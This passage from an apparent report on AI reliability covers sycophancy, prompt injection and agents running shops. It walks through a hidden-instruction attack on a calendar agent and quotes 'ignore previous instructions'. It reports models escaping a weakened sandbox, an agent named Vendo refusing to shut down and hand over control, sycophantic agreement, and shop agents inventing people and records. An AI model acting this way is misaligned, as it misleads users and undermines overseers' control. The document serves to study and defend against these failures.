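Other tests found the same kind of problem at different rates. In July 2026 the company Searchable published the results of more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Perplexity gave a dead link, a copy or the wrong business in 10% of cases, Gemini in 5% and ChatGPT in 4%. Perplexity was worst in both tests, but Gemini and ChatGPT changed places. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, by the security company Netcraft, reports malicious links in 1.7% of four chatbots' answers about the login pages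 of large banks and retailers. A lower figure is to be expected because Netcraft counted only malicious links and asked about companies with plenty of genuine pages.

In response to Podqi's test, Google said it was pleased that Gemini had done best and added that Gemini shows links so people can check its answers. OpenAI said it was still improving ChatGPT's protections. Perplexity called itself "consistently the most accurate AI" in research tests and said it had never claimed to be right all the time, but it didn't explain the Stüssy answer.

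### Why training can reward agreement

A false claim can also come from the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. A team at Anthropic first documented it systematically in 2022. A sycophantic model may endorse a user's mistaken opinion, or give up a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?"

One likely cause is the stage of training in which workers compare responses. Developers use the workers' choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. In the standard method, the probability that a worker prefers response A to response B is

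1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

As an invented example, suppose a user states a false belief, and workers compare a response that corrects it with one that agrees. The workers recognise the error 30% of the time, and then they always prefer the correction. The other 70% of the time, they can't tell which response is right, and they choose the agreeable one in 80% of those cases because it is more pleasant. The agreeable response therefore wins 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the comparisons. To match that rate, the reward model has to score the agreeable response higher than the correction by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

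Developers next train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

e^((r_agree − r_correct)/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds rise about elevenfold, so a model that used to agree half the time would now agree 92% of the time, even though the workers only slightly preferred agreement. If they had recognised half of the errors instead of 30%, the agreeable response would have won only 40% of the comparisons, and the same training would have cut agreement to about 2%. Real training is messier, but the example shows why it matters so much whether the people judging the responses can tell when an answer is wrong.

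### Seven models under pressure

A team led by Marvin Slepian, a cardiologist at the University of Arizona, tested what happens when a user persists. The University of Arizona's *Study* describes the research, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. The team held long conversations with seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; Meta's Llama 3 70B; and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Some tests included repeated false statements, and others used increasingly argumentative prompts. The team also gave the models a second chance to correct their errors.

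Of the seven models, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. The team infers that more training data on a topic makes a model more resistant. Another possible reason, suggested by the example above, is that workers who compare responses are also less likely to recognise errors on obscure topics.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the team couldn't interpret reliably, so its ranking may reflect its tone more than how easily it changed its position. A clearer fault was what the team calls reverberation, where a model alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation. Slepian pointed out that anyone relying on such a model for a critical decision would get an answer that depended on when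 they asked.

Four of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all of their errors when they got a second chance. This sounds reassuring, but a model that changed its answer whenever anyone objected might do equally well. What matters is whether it changes wrong answers more readily than right ones. Let *a* be a model's accuracy before a challenge, *c* the share of its wrong answers that it then corrects and *v* the share of its right answers that it abandons. Its accuracy afterwards is

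a(1 − v) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and, when challenged, corrects all its errors but abandons a fifth of its right answers. Challenging every answer would lower its accuracy to 82% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1). The challenges would improve accuracy only if the model abandoned fewer than one in nine of its right answers. Some willingness to change is useful, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected its car-wash answer after Jo asked how the car would get washed.

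Slepian said the study had taken three years and that the same faults were still there. But the newest model his team tested, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, so the results can't show how today's leading models respond to a user who insists.

A system's agreement can do more harm when a user's false beliefs are part of an illness. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Østergaard (2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensively while writing his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them before he was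 admitted to a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

A single case, described in a preprint, can't establish Østergaard's conclusion that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. Mania often begins in early adulthood, and intense use of a chatbot could be an early symptom as well as a cause. The case is better evidence that ChatGPT kept confirming beliefs a friend would probably have questioned.

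### The checks that people have

People also believe planted sources and give in to pressure. The researchers who cited bixonimania evidently hadn't read the paper carefully, and the journal's reviewers didn't catch the error either. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time after everyone else in the group had given it.

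But a person who is suspicious can open the paper and read the acknowledgements, look up the university or ask a colleague who knows about eyes. Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online* similarly suggests being wary of a retailer that has almost no presence outside its own website. A chatbot with search could make many of these checks and could look for a second, independent source. In these cases the systems either didn't look or didn't treat the lack of confirmation as a reason for doubt.

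A chatbot that accepts a fake disease as real can give the same false answer to everyone who asks, while an author who makes the same mistake misleads the readers of one article.

### What reduces the problem

Companies can remove false sources once they know about them. In June 2026 Ask Silver, a British company that checks for scams, found that a ChatGPT answer cited two fake copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website as sources. OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index. Like adding hand-made positions to KataGo's training, removing fake sites deals with problems that somebody has already noticed.

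Publishing a correction is another remedy, but it doesn't always work. It seems to have worked for bixonimania, which became famous as a hoax. However, when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, the models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles on the subject. A correction can help only if the search finds it and the model gives it more weight than the pages that repeat the claim.

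Warnings would help when the system can't tell whether a source is genuine. ChatGPT's 24% was far from adequate, but it was twelve times Perplexity's rate, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low figures. Researchers who commented on bixonimania want an open, standardised evaluation of health models that measures how easily they accept false information as well as how many errors they make.

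Sycophancy needs a different remedy, since there may be no false page to remove. If workers reward agreement because they can't recognise errors, developers could have experts compare the responses, or give the workers a verified answer to check the responses against. Users can avoid telling the model what they hope to hear. "Is this lump likely to be harmless?" leads the model less than "I'm sure this lump is harmless." Asking again in a new conversation removes the earlier argument from the model's input, but doesn't prevent a mistake that the model would make without any pressure.

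For shopping, Podqi advises people to treat any "official" address from a chatbot as unverified and to look for local shops through the brand's main website. For health, money and anything else that matters, Germain advises people to find the page the information came from and judge that. Both suggestions work, but following them uses some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

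## Commands hidden in the material a system reads

In a prompt injection, somebody puts text into material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Many agents can send messages, change files or spend money, so an injected instruction can lead to a wrong action, not just the wrong answer that usually results from a false claim on a web page.

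### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness joins everything a model receives into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. If *s* stands for the developer's instructions, *u* for the user's request and *d* for the text of a web page, the model calculates

P(next token | s, u, d)

A conventional program can keep commands and data apart. A spreadsheet will add up figures that a stranger typed in, but a sentence in one of the cells won't make it delete the column. A language model processes every part of its input with the same weights, so any part can affect the output. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong part. Developers also can't train a model to ignore the page it is reading,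 because it needs the page to do its job, and users sometimes want it to follow instructions they didn't write, such as a program's installation guide.

Suppose a choir member asks an agent to find the next rehearsal on the choir's website and add it to her calendar. Somebody has added an instruction to the page, in text too pale for visitors to notice, for AI assistants to also create a reminder to buy raffle tickets.

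1. The harness passes the request to the model, which responds with a command to open the page.
2. The harness fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input. The colour is lost, so the pale line now looks like all the others.
3. The model calculates its next output from the whole sequence. The line concerns calendar entries, as the task does, and in training text a request often comes just before somebody complies with it. The model outputs two calendar commands.
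4. The harness carries out both, because the agent has permission to write to the calendar and nothing records which sentence led to which command.
5. The model reports that the rehearsal is in the calendar and doesn't mention the raffle.

An unwanted reminder is harmless, but if the agent also had access to her email, the same steps could lead it to forward a private message.

### How people judge a request

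The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan compare the model with a drive-through worker in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay published on Schneier's blog in January 2026. A customer orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. The worker refuses, because people judge a request in context, considering what they see and hear, who is asking, and what is appropriate in their role. They also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong.

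Schneier argues that language models reduce these layers to similarity between pieces of text. A worker who isn't sure can ask the boss, but a model usually decides without asking, partly because developers have trained it to give answers and please its users. Schneier uses "prompt injection" more broadly than most researchers on agents, to include users who persuade a chatbot to break its own rules. His argument applies at least as well to hidden text on a web page, since the model has even less information about who wrote it.

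People fall for fraud too, as Schneier acknowledges. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man pretending to be a police officer phoned fast-food managers and persuaded them to strip-search their employees. One reader commented under Schneier's essay that models of human language will fall for scams because humans do. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also begun to compare prompt injection with the manipulation of employees.

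The interruption reflex is far from reliable, but many of the scams that defeat it are slow, and the scammer has to work on each victim. A worker who has just refused to empty the cash drawer will also be on guard if the same customer comes back. A model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so an attacker can keep trying different wordings with very little effort.

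The essay calls prompt injection an unsolvable problem, but it also says that nobody knows whether a model could be immune to it while trusted commands and untrusted text share a channel. The second, more cautious claim is easier to defend. In July, Schneier (2026) repeated in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prevention is impossible in general, but added that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader objected that the paper Schneier relied on is about users trying to get round a chatbot's rules, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

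### What 272,000 attempts found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. Each of its 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of the outside material the agent would read. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

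Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two weren't tested on equal terms, because Gemini could reason before acting and Claude Opus 4.5 could not. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

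Real attackers would usually have a harder time than the competition's participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But real attackers may get several turns, and they don't always need to hide what happened. The competition wasn't fully independent of the companies whose models it tested. AI companies helped sponsor it and employ some of the paper's co-authors, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

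*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. That competition tested 22 models with different scenarios, so its rates aren't comparable with the later ones.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

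1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At *p* = 1%, ten attempts succeed at least once with probability 9.6%. A hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Published results show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that also hosted the 2026 competition. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without added safeguards. The other rows come from Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier quotes in his July post. The last column shows the results expected if attempts were independent.

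| Model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success within all attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

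The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after a hundred attempts on each scenario the overall rate will be about 10%, instead of the 63% the formula predicts. An agent in one of the weak scenarios is still almost certain to be compromised.

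An attacker may need only one try at each agent. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying a command hidden in it, the expected number of hijacked agents is 20, whether or not the failures are independent.

### What the system cards report

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest hijacking rate in Anthropic's comparison, at 2.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the new model's abilities and safety tests, reports rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies used attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 20.0% in Anthropic's results. The two tests evidently differed, so they don't show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack as Claude Opus 5.

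Each company's newer model did much better than its predecessor. The best single-attempt results are also hard to reconcile with Schneier's claim in January that models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader. But the tests had no human participants, so they can't show how an office worker would have compared.

Anthropic reports an even better result for Claude Opus 5 in a browser, where attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those scenarios aren't a random sample of what the agent will meet, because an attacker looks for cases the testers missed. Even if they were, a perfect record in 129 scenarios would only rule out a failure rate above about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Four days before Claude Opus 5 came out, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken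 AI agents within ten days, including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

Both companies have since released newer models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. But when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks, users' attempts to get round a model's rules, had got worse in testing (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

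### Training and filters

Developers train models on examples of injections and reward them for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI generates these examples with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and says GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23%.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't always give it a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks. The most effective new attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the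 larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the team's four tests.

The researchers think the attacking tools kept reusing a few tricks in different words, much as KataGo's training positions covered only attacks that were already known. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to attack.

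Filters examine outside text before the model reads it, or check the model's actions. In the same experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did under one test, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, along with any information the agent needed from it.

Other safeguards have worked better. VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%. They helped Claude Opus 4.6 much less in a graphical interface, where the success rate within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%.

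### Limits on what an agent can do

Training and most filters make a wrong decision less likely, whereas ordinary software enforces a limit on permissions after the model has decided. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* similarly distinguishes safety training from measures in the product, such as restricting network access or running the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from other systems.

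Let *P* be the set of actions that the harness will carry out, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* would do. The worst an attacker can achieve with one action is

max h(a), for a in P

This formula doesn't include the probability that an injection succeeds. If the harness has no command for sending email, no wording on any web page can make the agent send one. An agent that has to read private files still can't leak them if it has no way to send anything out.

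The rules can also depend on where information came from. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach, known as information flow control, to block injections deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Software labels each piece of data by its source, and fixed rules determine what the agent may do with it. For example, a rule might forbid payments once text from an unknown website has entered the model's input. The rule applies even if the model rates the payment as certainly legitimate.

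These limits work only if the software enforces them properly, because a weak barrier leaves the outcome to the model's judgement again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and set tasks that models could usually solve only by escaping it. Without any injected instructions, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

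Limits also can't stop an attacker from misusing an action that the agent needs. An email assistant must be able to mark messages as read, which is all the attack on the contract deadline required. A researcher at the security company Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine, "The agent already has the permissions it needs" (*Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*). Ox Security sells protection against such attacks, but the competition supports the point, since its designers chose harmful actions closely related to each agent's task.

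The system can ask a person before taking actions that are both necessary and risky. It matters whether the model or the harness decides when to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to get the user's approval. In difficult workplace tests, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Some transactions still went through without approval because the model applies the policy itself. A harness could instead hold every payment until the user confirms it. This would not depend on the model applying a policy, but it would depend on the user reading the request. The request should come from the harness and show the actual amount and recipient, because a hijacked model might describe the payment misleadingly.

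Every limit makes an agent less useful. Schneier says people want agents to be fast, smart and secure, but can have only two of the three. For the drive-through, he would choose fast and secure, with a system that handles food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

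## Judgement in long and open-ended work

An agent can also fail at a long task without anyone attacking it. A user who asks a single question usually states what they want, and the model answers once. Running a shop or preparing a client's tax return takes many steps, most of which nobody specifies. The agent has to decide what matters, notice when a plan has failed, turn down bad requests and judge when to ask a person.

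### How errors compound

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, that the steps are independent and that one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

qⁿ

At 99% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. For 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000.

This overstates the problem when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs a share *r* of them before they do any damage, its chance of success becomes

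[1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)]ⁿ

With the same 99% success rate per step, an agent that repairs half its mistakes would complete 100 steps 61% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten would do so 90% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the second agent would succeed 37% of the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found signs that repairing mistakes helps in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growing length of tasks that agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

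Agents can fix mistakes most easily when the mistakes are obvious. When a program crashes, the agent can see that something is wrong, but when an agent running a shop sells an item below cost, the customer is happy and no error message appears. Some mistakes are also hard to undo, such as spending money on stock that nobody wants.

### A small shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as its wholesaler. The shop's full history wouldn't fit into the model's input, so the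 agent kept notes of things like its cash balance. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

The agent found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk, took up an employee's suggestion to accept pre-orders and refused requests for harmful items. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online in the United States, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had hallucinated. It lost the most on metal cubes, which had become an office craze. It quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, then sold them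 for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked the agent into giving them discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and said it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, a fault closely related to sycophancy.

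The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real employee said so, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and later wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

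Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. The agent's own output may have sustained it, since each invented detail became part of the input to later steps. The episode ended with the agent inventing a meeting with the security team. According to its notes, the team had explained that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified the agent to believe it was human. The agent then worked normally again, so a return to normal behaviour doesn't guarantee that an agent's records are true.

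### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop did with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent also got better tools, which let it track customers and orders, see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

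One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The procedure prevented mistakes that the agent had rarely noticed after making them.

Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

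Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, which Anthropic thinks is why it had many of the same blind spots. If an agent misses 10% of its mistakes and an independent checker also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the checker misses exactly the same mistakes as the agent, 10% still get past both.

Employees continued to find weaknesses, and each time a person had to step in. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agents could research onion suppliers, but they didn't check whether the contract was legal, and both were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ people. After a vote on what to call the existing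 chief executive, it also announced that an employee named Mihir was the new one.

Anthropic makes Claude and designed the trial, which had no human shopkeeper for comparison. It changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, while its employees were getting tired of haggling. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

### Journalists as customers

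Anthropic next gave the Wall Street Journal's newsroom control of a vending machine. Within days, according to the Journal's account quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, the agent had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that reporters had persuaded it to buy for marketing. It also ordered a live fish. In a Journal passage quoted by FlowingData, one editor told the agent that it was breaking a made-up company rule and had to stop charging for goods, and it set every price to zero. Toohey (2025) reports in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* that the agent ended the three-week trial more than $1,000 in the red, although the Journal's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars.

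A later agent from Andon Labs was harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked the agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference and tried to make it misbehave. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. One editor forged a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo still refused. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a person. An agent should refuse such a request from a stranger, but refusing it from its operator would be a serious fault.

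Vendo had more trouble with the ordinary work. With dozens of requests coming in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. Such false entries are especially hard for an agent to repair, because it relies on its own notes to work out what remains to be done. Vendo then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent is really good with a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

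### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

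After about five months, a little over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue and the cost of the AI at about $20,000 each. As an example of poor pricing, it cites a history of the atomic bomb that costs $48 in the shop but normally sells for $25.

The shop probably lost more than the fall in its budget. If the revenue went back into the budget, the shop spent about $60,000. Five months' rent was $37,500 and the AI cost $20,000, which leaves only $2,500 for stock, wages and everything else. Somebody must be paying some of the costs from other funds.

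An agent can lose track of a problem it has already identified, as Luna, an AI store manager, did with an employee who was often late. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Stan writes that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training before recommending dismissal, but etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning.

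The shop's employees notice much of what Luna misses. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. However, etailment reports that Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for problems themselves.

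Mona, the AI agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, has made mistakes that resemble the car-wash error. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, so such errors aren't limited to Claude. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Lichtenberg reports, however, that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

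These losses are weak evidence about AI managers in general. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a matching business with a human manager. Profit also wasn't the founders' main aim; they told Observer they wanted to find out what agents can and can't handle. Petersson said in June that he didn't think people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine, but he expected AI to take about two years to reach a business like Walmart and five to reach health care. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, because Andon Labs released Pion, an agent designed to run any company, in September.

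### Tax returns and research questions

Tests of professional work have clearer standards than running a shop does. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* include 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files in total, covering individual returns, partnerships, estates and international taxation. The agent has to investigate the client's records and identify issues the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of a rubric, which lists what good work should contain. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

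The table gives the pass rates of five leading models in November 2026 on the tax test and on Surge's similar tests for healthcare and finance. Surge states the 95% threshold only for the tax test, so the columns may not be directly comparable.

| Model | Tax | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | 34.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 31.2% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
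| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% | 28.4% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.2% | 23.6% | 30.5% |

A pass rate of 10.8% doesn't mean that 89.2% of the work was wrong. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally important items, so that an attempt needs at least 19 to pass. If an agent meets each item with probability *a*, independently of the others, it passes with probability

a²⁰ + 20a¹⁹(1 − a)

At *a* = 0.82 this is about 10%, so an agent could do four-fifths of the work correctly and still fail nine times out of ten. The strict threshold makes sense for tax, where one missed item can lead to a penalty. But an accountant who only wants a first draft to correct might find the agent useful if finding its mistakes takes less time than doing the work.

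The differences between the top three models on the tax test are too small to matter. All but one of the tax scores on Surge's list are multiples of 0.4%, which is consistent with five attempts at each assignment. If so, the top three passed 27, 24 and 23 attempts out of 250. Surge gives no pass rate for human accountants. It also sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from tests that show a need for more training.

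Two of Surge's other tests come closer to measuring judgement. In one, agents must follow a company handbook of about 100 pages while they work, and the best model scored 52.3%. The other has 60 programming tasks in which agents must spot hidden risks and recognise when technically correct code should not be released. The best score was 50.6%.

Research involves even more open-ended decisions. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. Two case studies are too few to establish how often agents would fail at research, but they do show that agents can carry out experiments without producing research that specialists accept. A test that only checked the code would miss this difference.

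### METR's time horizons

The most favourable evidence on long work comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the task and recorded how long the successful attempts took. METR runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve to estimate how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

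In METR's original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. Most of the new figures fell within the original margins of error, which suggests that the first results didn't depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours at 50% but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR's list of updates contained no newer model by mid-August. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon, a curve of the kind METR uses has the form

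p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

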